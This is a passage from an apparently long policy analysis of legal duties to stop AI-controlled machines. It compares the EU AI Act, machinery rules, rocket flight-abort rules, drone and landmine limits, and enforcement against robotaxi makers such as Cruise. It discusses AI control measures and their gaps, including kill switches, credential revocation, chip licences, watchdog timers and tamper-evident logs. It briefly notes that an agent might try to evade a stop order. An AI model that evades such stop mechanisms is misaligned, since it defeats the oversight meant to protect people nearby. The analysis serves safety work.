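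Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. A company can therefore stop one faulty agent without closing its business. MuleSoft claims that the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

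The product can block only the credentials it manages. If an engineer gave the agent a password for the robots' control server directly, the agent could still use it after its other keys were blocked. Even with every credential blocked, a robot that has already accepted an order to lift a pallet will finish lifting it unless its own controller requires continuing permission.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building operating licences into AI chips so that they run only with a valid authorisation. Whoever issues the licences could stop a model by refusing to renew those for the chips it runs on, even if the data centre's owner would not cooperate. Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank acknowledges that they would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to such chips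 would also have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip contained the mechanism.

A chip licence that must be renewed works like a watchdog timer with a very long time limit. If each licence lasts a week and renewal dates are spread evenly, a chip keeps running for an average of three and a half days after the issuer decides to refuse renewal. A one-minute licence would stop the chip far sooner, but a one-minute fault in the licensing service could then stop every licensed data centre. Refusing a licence also stops everything the chip is doing, so the issuer would have to know which chips were running the dangerous model and what else depended on them.

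Chip licences would do little to stop the robots themselves. The scheme is meant for cutting-edge AI chips, but a cheap processor can steer a robot along a stored route. Older chips without the licensing mechanism could also keep running a copy of the model. Licences are therefore better suited to stopping a large model whose developer has lost control of it than to protecting a warehouse worker from a robot.

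A company that buys a product for stopping AI agents can test how well it protects people near a robot. The company loads the robot, sets it moving in a closed area, revokes the agent's credentials and measures how far the robot travels before it stops. It should then repeat the test with the network disconnected and with the model's servers unavailable, because the robot may respond differently in each case.

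## Existing rules that require machines to be stoppable

Legislators had saws, rockets and landmines in mind when they wrote most of the laws that require machines to be stoppable. These laws are still useful models for AI, because turning a vague duty into a rule that an inspector can apply always means specifying the same five things: a trigger, the action it requires, a time limit, a figure for how reliably the stop must work, and who checks. The 2018 Termination Obligation includes only a trigger and an action, both loosely worded.

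### The stop button in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers both assessment and stopping, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. As the European Commission's *Article 9* sets out, the provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them in much the same order as under ISO 12100, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, a provider could commit to a stop that fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts. The Act does not require any particular figure, but the provider must set its threshold before testing, so it cannot choose one to fit the results.

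The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". However, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the requirement, so a provider can argue that its system needs no stop button. The article sets no time limit or reliability figure for the stop, and it does not oblige people to use it.

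Article 26 places that obligation on the deployer. According to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must suspend a system if it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may present a risk. It must also inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay", but the duty to suspend has no time limit of its own. A deployer with poor monitoring cannot simply claim it didn't know about a risk, because the test is what it had reason to believe. The duty to suspend applies whether or not anyone has lost control, so a supermarket would have to suspend a high-risk robot that obeys every command but keeps misreading people on crutches.

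None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own European safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

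Older designs will be exempt from the new duties, including the stop requirement. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of an AI-controlled insulin pump before August 2028, it can keep selling that model under the exemption until it changes the design significantly. The exemption could last for years, though a large enough software update would end it.

### How the Omnibus treats machinery

Most robots will follow a different route because the Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that covers cars and aircraft, where almost none of the high-risk duties apply directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

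The European Union requires the additions to reflect certain parts of the AI Act, including those on risk management and human oversight, and therefore the stop button, but not Article 26. The omission makes some sense because the additions will go into an annex of design requirements, which bind manufacturers. But it leaves a warehouse company with no explicit duty under either law to suspend a robot it has reason to think is dangerous. European workplace law separately requires employers to keep equipment safe for their staff, but a pedestrian injured by a delivery robot would have to rely mainly on national law.

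The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, about eighteen months before the AI additions are due. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that halts the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks (European Union, 2026). A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. The regulation's rules on operating modes and restarting resemble those in ISO's emergency-stop standard.

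The regulation's emergency-stop section does not apply to the driving of mobile machines. For driving, the regulation requires brakes, and autonomous machines must either stay inside a protected zone or detect people and obstacles nearby. Under this regulation, a delivery robot could lawfully have no emergency-stop button for its wheels, which are its main hazard. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless warehouse trucks, does require one.

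Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition makes a watchdog timer a legal requirement, although the manufacturer sets its length. Because losing control triggers the stop automatically, nobody has to stop the machine after losing the means to do so.

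### Supervising an autonomous machine

The regulation also covers remote supervision of autonomous machines. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but do nothing else. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive, so a company could not lawfully run it unsupervised.

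One part of this rule seems badly drafted. The supervisor may remotely start, move or stop the machine only while able to see its surroundings, directly or through cameras, and while its protective devices work. That restriction is sensible for starting or moving the machine, but read literally, it also blocks the remote stop when the camera feed fails, which is when a supervisor may most want it. The regulation reduces the risk by requiring the machine to perform its safety functions by itself, but a manufacturer would do better to keep the stop command available at all times.

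A lost connection presumably makes the supervisory function inactive, so the robot should stop operating. The regulation also requires that a communication failure not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that loses its connection halfway across a road therefore must not stop there. It has to finish crossing or turn back first, using only its onboard software.

The regulation directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which Mackworth's volunteers could not sustain. It defines supervision as non-permanent and requires the machine to alert the supervisor to danger, so the supervisor depends on the machine to detect that danger.

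The European Union also requires machines whose behaviour changes through learning to stay within their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at all times. The maker must enable recording of the safety software's decisions and keep the data for a year so that an authority can check compliance. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, a requirement that goes beyond ISO 13849-1.

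Manufacturers of most machines assess their own compliance, but an independent testing body must take part in the assessment if a machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. The warehouse robot described earlier would probably not need an independent body, because it navigates with learned software but relies on a conventional scanner to stop. The rule gives manufacturers a useful incentive to keep AI out of the stop circuit.

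### Aborting a rocket flight

A rocket that veers off course may threaten a town within seconds, and nobody can stop it in midair. American operators can protect the public through flight abort, which usually means cutting the engines or blowing up the rocket while the debris will still fall into the sea. Part 450 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists flight abort as one of four strategies for controlling hazards, along with physical containment, flight hazard analysis and adjustments for wind. In March 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration announced that all launch and reentry licensing would now take place under Part 450, which it describes as a merger of four older rules (FAA, 2026).

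The abort system must be more reliable where an accident would do more harm. The measure of harm is conditional expected casualties, the average number of people a particular failure would kill or seriously injure if it happened. FAA slides (2024) give a threshold of 0.01, or one casualty per hundred such failures, outside the areas the operator controls. Above that threshold, the abort system needs a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence.

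Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding design standard applies, for which the FAA published draft guidance in the Federal Register (2025). Below 0.001, the operator does not need an abort system. Part 450 therefore no longer requires one for every mission, as Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021) pointed out in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*.

Operators demonstrate the 0.999 reliability by analysis rather than by destroying 2,995 rockets. An earlier rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required them to use a statistically valid reliability model, and the current figure is also a design reliability. Such an analysis covers only the failures that engineers include in it. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's first complete Starship tumbled out of control over the Gulf of Mexico. The abort system set off its explosives, but the rocket held together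 for about 40 more seconds. The components had worked, but the engineers had underestimated what it would take to break up the vehicle.

### Aborting before it is too late, or without data

The operator calculates flight safety limits before launch, and the abort system must end the flight if valid data show that the rocket has crossed one. Part 450 also requires an abort if the rocket is approaching conditions that are likely to disable the abort system and could cross a limit if it kept flying. For example, the rocket may start to spin in a way that will soon break its radio link.

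The rocket operator can fulfill this duty because it requires them to act while the abort system still works. The operator also knows in advance which measurements will trigger the duty, whereas the 2018 draft of the Termination Obligation did not specify what measurements would trigger its own.

A rocket can also be flying normally while the people responsible for it don't know where it is. The FAA's guidance on these rules, *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), has a section on data loss. Under the earlier regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile as *Data loss flight time and planned safe flight state analyses*, the operator calculates the shortest time in which the rocket could go from normal flight to a position from which its debris would reach a protected area. The flight may continue without tracking data for no longer than that.

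Suppose a rocket's debris would currently land 60 kilometres short of a protected coast, after allowing for its spread, and the worst malfunction could move the impact point towards the coast at ten kilometres per second. The rocket could threaten the coast after six seconds. If the abort command takes one second to work, the operator must send it within five seconds of losing the data. The same calculation could set how long a delivery robot may go unsupervised, using the distance to the nearest road and the robot's top speed.

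Under this rule, safety officials will sometimes destroy a healthy rocket. In May 2017, they ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron about four minutes after launch from New Zealand because they had lost its data. The company later found that the rocket had been on course and that a contractor had misconfigured a piece of ground equipment. Losing a test rocket over the ocean was acceptable for the sake of certainty, but ending a flight can also expose the public to more risk than continuing it. Part 450 requires operators to design their limits to avoid such aborts.

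The FAA reviews these analyses before it grants a licence. During flight, an onboard computer often decides whether to terminate, because a person on the ground would be slower and would depend on a radio link. Regulators therefore already accept termination without a human decision, provided people set the rules beforehand and experts have checked them.

### Drones that lose their link

In Europe, most classes of drone between 250 grams and 25 kilograms that people may fly without prior authorisation must have a reliable and predictable way to recover the control link if it is lost. If that fails, the drone must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. This is mainly a design requirement, and the manufacturer must show compliance before selling the drone.

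Class C6 drones, which may fly beyond the pilot's sight in certain standard operations, must have a termination device that is independent of the automatic flight control. The device forces the drone down and stops it from flying on horizontally. This applies the principle of an independent off-switch to aircraft, although using the switch means a controlled crash. The crash is acceptable because the operator must keep uninvolved people out of the area below.

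For riskier flights, operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The operator defines a volume of air in which the drone will fly, with a buffer on the ground around it. Under the stricter containment level in the version Europe adopted in 2019, the drone's chance of leaving the volume had to be less than one in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure could take it beyond the buffer. The newer version grades containment as low, medium or high according to the risk in the neighbouring area.

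A limit set per flight hour permits more accidents as a fleet grows. A thousand drones, each flying four hours daily, would complete 4,000 flight hours a day. At one escape per 10,000 hours, a drone would leave its volume every two and a half days on average.

The American rules for small drones, in Part 107, place more responsibility on the pilot. The pilot must ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to other people, aircraft or property if control is lost "for any reason". The regulation does not require a return-to-home program or set a time limit. It ordinarily requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight, and in August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight.

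Part 107 is more exact about drones that fly over people. In two of its categories, a collision must not injure someone more severely than a rigid object transferring a set amount of energy would, about 15 joules in one category and 34 in the other. Even if every control fails and a compliant drone falls on someone, the injury stays within that limit. The delivery robot carries about 40 joules at full speed, so a similar limit could work for small ground robots, but it would exclude almost any useful car.

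### Landmines with an expiry date

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, from 1996, probably contains the clearest numerical duty to self-terminate. It covers anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or artillery, or that soldiers lay outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

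If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after the first month, but no more than ten may still be able to explode on contact after four months. If no more mines destroy themselves after day 30, the backup has to disable 99 out of every 100 that remain. That rate is realistic because the backup can be very simple. The mine needs a battery to detonate, and the battery runs down. An emergency-stop circuit that halts a machine when the current fails uses the same principle.

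The trigger is the passage of time, so the mine needs no sensor or radio link. Nobody has to decide whether human control has been lost, because the army gave it up when it scattered the mines. A lawmaker could similarly require certain autonomous machines to stop on a fixed date unless a person renews their permission, like a watchdog timer set in days.

The treaty is weak on verification because governments report the steps they have taken to meet the technical requirements, but no international inspector tests the mines. The treaty also requires manufacturers to design and construct mines to meet the limits, so governments can dispute whether mines that perform worse in the field violate it. Somebody clearing a field cannot tell a mine with a flat battery from a live one, so the land remains dangerous to work on even if the mines meet the treaty's limits.

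More than 150 countries accept the stricter Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left it but remain bound by the protocol, so its numerical limits now matter more in practice.

### AI in power stations and waterworks

Under the AI Act, a system in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component. The Omnibus narrowed that term by limiting safety functions to those intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. A component still qualifies under the alternative test if its failure endangers people or property. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status.

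The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how narrow the high-risk category is. It includes software that adjusts traffic lights according to the traffic, but not a robot that patrols a heating plant, because the robot only detects problems. The Commission also excludes a program that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid because the link to harm is indirect, although it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

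By that reasoning, the program whose recommendations power-station operators always accept would probably be exempt from the stop requirement too. A court might disagree, since the Act also covers components whose failure endangers people. The Commission looks mainly at a system's purpose. For a duty to keep control, it would make more sense to consider whether the operators could run the grid safely without the system.

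Montana came close to requiring a way to shut off AI control of critical infrastructure. The Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing resources. As introduced, the bill also required anyone who let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return to human operation within a reasonable time. It also required deployers to consider what a full shutdown would disrupt, and to review and test a fallback plan every year.

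Montana's Act, as enacted, does not require a shutdown mechanism, although some published summaries still say it does. It requires a deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The deployer may develop this policy after deploying the system. A water company could therefore comply by writing a suitable policy, even if it had no way to run its pumps by hand.

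California's SB 833, also from 2025, would instead have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor an AI system in real time and approve its plans and actions before it carried them out. The bill did not become law that year. Prior approval works for a maintenance schedule but is too slow for a grid controller that has to respond within a second.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies from several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They advised operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, build in failsafe mechanisms, and avoid using large language models to make safety decisions. They also warned that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant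 without it. Montana's original bill did not directly address this risk, although returning a plant to human operation does little good if the staff on duty no longer know how to run it. The guidance is voluntary and sets no deadline or failure rate.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Required action | Time limit | Reliability | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, provider (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Putting a high-risk system on the market or into service | Give people a way to halt it in a safe state, where appropriate | None | Thresholds that the provider sets | The provider or a testing body, depending on the product |
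| AI Act, deployer (same dates) | Reason to think that the system may present a risk | Suspend use and inform others | None for suspension | None | Public authorities, usually afterwards |
| Machinery Regulation, emergency stop | A person operates it | Stop the hazardous process | As quickly as possible without new risks | Depends on the risk assessment | The manufacturer, and a testing body for learned safety functions |
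| Machinery Regulation, remote control | Loss of control, a stop signal, a fault or a missing signal | Stop automatically | Immediately, but the manufacturer sets the signal timer | Depends on the risk assessment | As above |
| US rockets | A crossed limit, a threat to the abort system or too long without data | Abort the flight | Calculated for each flight | 0.999 at 95% confidence for the most dangerous flights | The FAA, before launch |
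| European drones | A lost link, or a risk of leaving the flight volume | Recover the link or end the flight | None in general | One escape in 10,000 flight hours under the stricter 2019 level | The manufacturer, a testing body or the aviation authority |
| US small drones | Loss of control for any reason | Avoid undue hazard | None | None | Mainly the pilot |
| Landmines | Passage of time | Self-destruct, then deactivate | 30 and 120 days | 90% and 99.9% | Each government |
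| Montana's 2025 Act | AI controls critical infrastructure | Develop a risk management policy | None, and it may follow deployment | None | No outside inspector |
| CISA's joint guidance | AI in operational technology | Keep human oversight and a failsafe | None | None | The operator, voluntarily |

### What carries over to AI

The reliability figures for rockets and mines could carry over most easily. A lawmaker could require an AI-controlled robot's brakes and power switches to work 999 times in 1,000, because they are as testable as a fuse. The AI Act leaves the number to the provider, which is understandable for a law that covers both recruitment software and insulin pumps. A rule limited to machines that can injure people could be much more precise, and it could require higher reliability where a failure would hurt more people, as the FAA does.

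The rocket triggers are harder to copy. A rocket has a planned flight corridor, and the danger depends largely on its position and speed, so engineers can calculate before launch which positions are too dangerous. A warehouse truck on fixed aisles and a delivery robot with an approved route have similarly defined paths.

A general-purpose robot can cause serious harm while staying within limits on speed, force and location. Its maker can set these limits and a simple monitor can enforce them, but a humanoid in a kitchen can stand in a permitted place, move slowly and still pour boiling water over a child. No measurement of position would distinguish pouring water into a cup from pouring it onto a hand. The Machinery Regulation's requirement to stay within a defined task is similarly hard to apply, because the robot is sold on its owner's ability to give it new tasks.

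An AI agent that acts through computer networks resembles a rocket even less. It is possible to calculate how long a rocket may keep flying without data because physics limits how far it can travel in five seconds. Nobody has a comparable limit for how many systems an agent could reach in that time, unless its operator first restricts its network access and the passwords it can use. The rule then applies more to those restrictions, which people can check, than to the agent.

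Stopping most AI systems would also do more harm than stopping these older devices. An aborted rocket falls into empty sea, and no civilian depends on a working landmine. A ventilator that shut itself down after 30 days without renewal would kill its patient, so an expiry date suits a delivery robot but not life support. A rocket also flies for only minutes, in a configuration the FAA has reviewed, and a mine never receives a software update, whereas a robot fleet may need at least partial re-verification every month.

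Finally, the mine limit rests on the assumption that mines fail more or less independently. If 10,000 robots each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing to stop on command, about ten will keep moving, and staff can chase them. If the robots instead share one software fault that has a one in 1,000 chance of blocking the command, all 10,000 will keep moving when it does. Both fleets meet a limit of one failure in 1,000. A rule for AI fleets would therefore also need to limit how many machines may fail to stop at the same time.

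## Enforcement, with automated vehicles as the main record

A limit on how many robots may fail to stop at the same time protects people only if an authority can discover a breach and respond to it. The best evidence on how such enforcement works comes from automated vehicles. Regulators have licensed, investigated, suspended and fined their makers, and in one case federal prosecutors filed a criminal charge. Warehouse robots and software agents have no comparable enforcement record.

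### Eight tools and the duties they reach

The table lists the tools roughly in the order in which a regulator can use them.

| Tool | Use for the public safety obligation | Use for the termination obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Withhold it until the assessment and controls are adequate | Require a working off-switch in advance |
| Incident report | Find out where the assessment was wrong | Learn that control was lost, if the law makes this reportable |
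| Inspection | Check the records and test the controls | Test the off-switch by using it |
| Suspension | Keep machines off the road until the company repeats the assessment | Order the company to end the operation |
| Recall | Make the maker repair a faulty control | Repair a faulty off-switch, usually while the machines keep running |
| Fine | Punish a missing or careless assessment | Punish delay, if a law requires termination |
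| Prosecution | Punish lies and gross neglect | The same |
| Civil liability | Compensate victims of a poor assessment | Compensate victims of a failure to stop |

The public safety obligation is much easier to enforce than the termination obligation, because a regulator can refuse the permit until it has seen the assessment. The termination obligation arises while the system is running, when most of the regulator's tools are too slow. A regulator may be able to suspend a permit within a day, but a car that no longer responds to its operator may have to stop within seconds, so the public depends on equipment approved beforehand.

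### California's permits and emergency directions

American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards and do not need federal approval before they sell a car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect. Permits for driverless services therefore come from the states.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the maker of a light vehicle must complete at least 100,000 test miles, half with a safety driver and half without, before it can offer a driverless service. By the 3/n rule, driving that distance without a crash would rule out only crash rates above one per 33,000 miles, so most of the argument that the car is safe has to come from the safety case. The safety case must cover at least 14 topics, and the maker must satisfy the Department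 of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

The rules on remote contact are more exact. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the maker of a driverless car must continuously monitor its communication link over a redundant network. The maker must also describe what the car will do if the link fails, and who is responsible for what once the car has stopped. Since July 2026, remote staff have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's blackout, one dispatcher had waited 53 minutes. The staff must also be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Because the rule uses "or", a company could argue that one of these abilities is enough, although a firefighter may need all three.

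Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its cars. The company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave, but a car stuck in traffic may stay longer without breaching the deadline. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that a company whose cars violate the closure may face permit restrictions or suspension.

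Police used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. They can now send the maker a notice of noncompliance, which it must answer within 72 hours. The DMV's announcement mentions no fine for a notice, but the notices give the department a record of violations that does not come from the company. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which it drives. A regulator that can only impose a total ban will hesitate to do so. The freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 left the rest of its service running.

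Federal law may preempt some of these rules. Inside Global Tech points out that requirements for equipment, such as the voice device that officials use to reach remote staff, may intrude on an area reserved for NHTSA.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the responsibilities that California places on a single manufacturer. A company that wants its car to count as self-driving must get it authorised and take responsibility for how it drives. If nobody in the car could take over, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey. This comes close to a legal duty to keep human control. Good software is not enough to meet the operator's duty, because the duty covers what happens when the software has a problem.

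The government must set safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, order a company to comply or compensate people, and impose fines. Special inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody has yet tested these powers in a serious case.

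### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, the United Nations forum in which governments agree on common vehicle rules approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the new Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and enter into force six months after the notice unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027. That is later than UN News expected in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which put entry into force about a month away.

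The United States is not part of that agreement but belongs to a separate one, under which the forum issues a parallel text that is not directly binding. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures how much to adopt, and gives written reasons if it adopts nothing. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

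Regulation No. 185 requires makers to have an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, monitor its performance on the road and equip it with a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which Japan's representative said that the text relies more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits software that changes every few weeks, but it also makes the authority depend on the maker's own analysis, as any safety case does.

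According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". A British working paper from October 2026 describes this as disabling the automated driving features until someone rescinds the order. Another British paper lists unresolved questions about what should happen after a car reaches its stopped state, including whether the driving feature must stay off. The working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

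European Union rules include a practical test of an off-switch, but only for cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the maker to show that somebody outside the moving car can override or deactivate the system. The speed limit for these cars is 30 kilometres an hour, and makers can now sell them in unlimited numbers. For other driverless vehicles, an exemption from certain approval rules covers only 1,500 registrations per type each year, which also limits how many cars a single software fault can affect.

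### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The car, which belonged to General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, although she was lying underneath the car, and began to pull over out of traffic, as Cruise had programmed it to do in such cases. The car dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

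The manoeuvre that further injured the pedestrian was a fallback to a minimal risk condition. Cruise had judged that a car stopped in a traffic lane after a collision was a hazard, which is usually true. California's rules still call for manufacturers to describe how a car with a failed driving system will, where practicable, move a safe distance away from traffic. An inspector who checked only that the fallback cleared the lane would have passed the Cruise car.

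Cruise met officials from the city, NHTSA and the DMV the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The employees at the meetings played a video but did not mention the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the whole recording. The DMV said Cruise showed it only the part up to the first stop, and that it heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

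| Date | Authority | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing | Unreasonable risk to the public, and misrepresented safety information |
| November 2023 | NHTSA | Oversaw a recall of 950 cars | Faulty response to collisions |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Penalty of $112,500 | Withheld information about the crash |
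| September 2024 | NHTSA | Penalty of $1.5 million and closer supervision | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 fine, with prosecution deferred for three years | False report intended to influence a federal investigation |

Two days after the DMV's suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. The DMV had suspended the permits without revoking them, but Cruise never regained them. The three financial penalties totaled about $2.1 million. The woman's settlement was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million.

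### Whether any of it enforced a duty to terminate

All three financial penalties were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for failing to stop a car or a fleet. If Cruise's employees had described the dragging at the first meeting, the same collision might have led to a recall and no fines. Companies that report honestly deserve this protection, because regulators can do little without honest reports. Britain has gone further and made it a crime to withhold safety information about an automated vehicle, with heavier sentences if somebody dies or suffers serious injury.

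A duty to terminate would not have saved the woman from being dragged, because the manoeuvre lasted only a few seconds. A remote supervisor could hardly have noticed it, understood it and stopped the car in that time. She needed software that kept the car still while a person might be underneath. Cruise made this change through the recall, which enforced the public safety obligation, but only after the injury.

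Cruise employees knew by 3 October that a car could drag somebody after a collision, but driverless cars with the same software kept running in California until the DMV intervened three weeks later. The Termination Obligation probably did not apply to the fleet, because Cruise could still switch off every car. The stricter rule based on gaps in human control would have required Cruise to withdraw the cars, because one had behaved in a way that its risk assessment did not cover while nobody could intervene. A duty to suspend a system whenever there is reason to consider it a risk, like the one in Article 26 of the AI Act, would have achieved the same result more directly.

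The DMV's suspension is the only measure in the table that ended Cruise's operation in California. It worked because Cruise obeyed it. The department could not stop the cars itself, but it did not need to, because a company with a valuable business and known executives has strong reasons to comply.

### Recalls and restrictions since Cruise

In a robotaxi recall, the company corrects the software, often over the air, and files the paperwork with NHTSA. The cars rarely come off the road. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* mentions Waymo's 2025 recall of more than 1,200 vehicles over a defect that had led to a series of minor crashes. The cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo had installed the fix in November 2024, about six months before the recall became public.

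Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reacted differently to a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025. It paused its driverless operations without an order from any authority, found that its software had wrongly predicted another car's movement, and recalled 270 vehicles.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 violations since the start of the school year. It had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while buses were running, but Waymo declined, and the district had no power to force it to. The district reported further violations after Waymo updated the software. When the maker designs the repair and certifies that it worked, a recall gives little protection if the repair fails. A temporary ban during school hours would have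 been crude, but compliance would have been easy to verify.

The freeway ban is closer to what Austin wanted. It stays in force until Waymo has shown that its correction works, so Waymo bears the burden of any delay.

### Proving when control was lost

The Cruise case depended on video that Cruise recorded, stored and chose how to present. A Florida trial in 2025 raised a similar problem. A Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on had killed a young woman in 2019. The plaintiffs asked for the data the car had recorded around the crash, and Tesla said it could not find them. The plaintiffs then hired an expert, which few victims can afford to do, and the expert recovered the data from the car's computer. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

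California requires each driverless car to record its sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can overwrite, and the maker must keep the data for three years. The rule would not have required a record of the dragging in the Cruise collision, which began after the impact. It also requires no record when a car loses its link and does not respond to a stop command, if there is no collision. Other California rules require reports of system failures and immobilised cars, but the company writes those reports.

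A termination duty needs a record of whether people could know what the machine was doing, intervene in time and make the intervention take effect. For a delivery robot, the log would have to include:

- every gap in the signal, as the robot and the control centre each recorded it
- the time at which each alert reached a supervisor, and the time of the response
- every stop command, the robot's acknowledgement and its measured speed afterwards

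The robot's clock has to agree with the clock at the other end of the control link. If the robot is allowed to drive for two seconds without contact and the clocks differ by three seconds, the log cannot show whether the robot exceeded the limit.

Engineers can make later changes to such a log detectable by including in each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry must then recalculate all the later ones. The company sends each car's newest fingerprint to the regulator once a minute, so if anyone changes entries recorded before then, the log will no longer match the regulator's copy. With 32-byte fingerprints, a fleet of 2,500 cars would send about 115 megabytes a day, less than a few minutes of high-quality video. The regulator receives no pictures of passengers or streets unless it later asks for the full record. A matching fingerprint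 shows only that nobody has changed the entries since it was sent, and can't show whether a sensor was wrong or the software failed to record an event.

Even a complete log may not show why the machine acted as it did. In a working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warns that investigators may be unable to reproduce an event or find its root cause when a driving system uses a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. This is a serious problem for a claim that the car was defective, but less so for a termination duty, which depends on whether people could stop the car and how soon they did.

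Lawmakers can also decide who bears the consequences when the record is missing. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. A termination law could treat a gap in the log as a loss of control, much as the rules for rockets already treat missing tracking data.

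### Incident reports and fines under the AI Act

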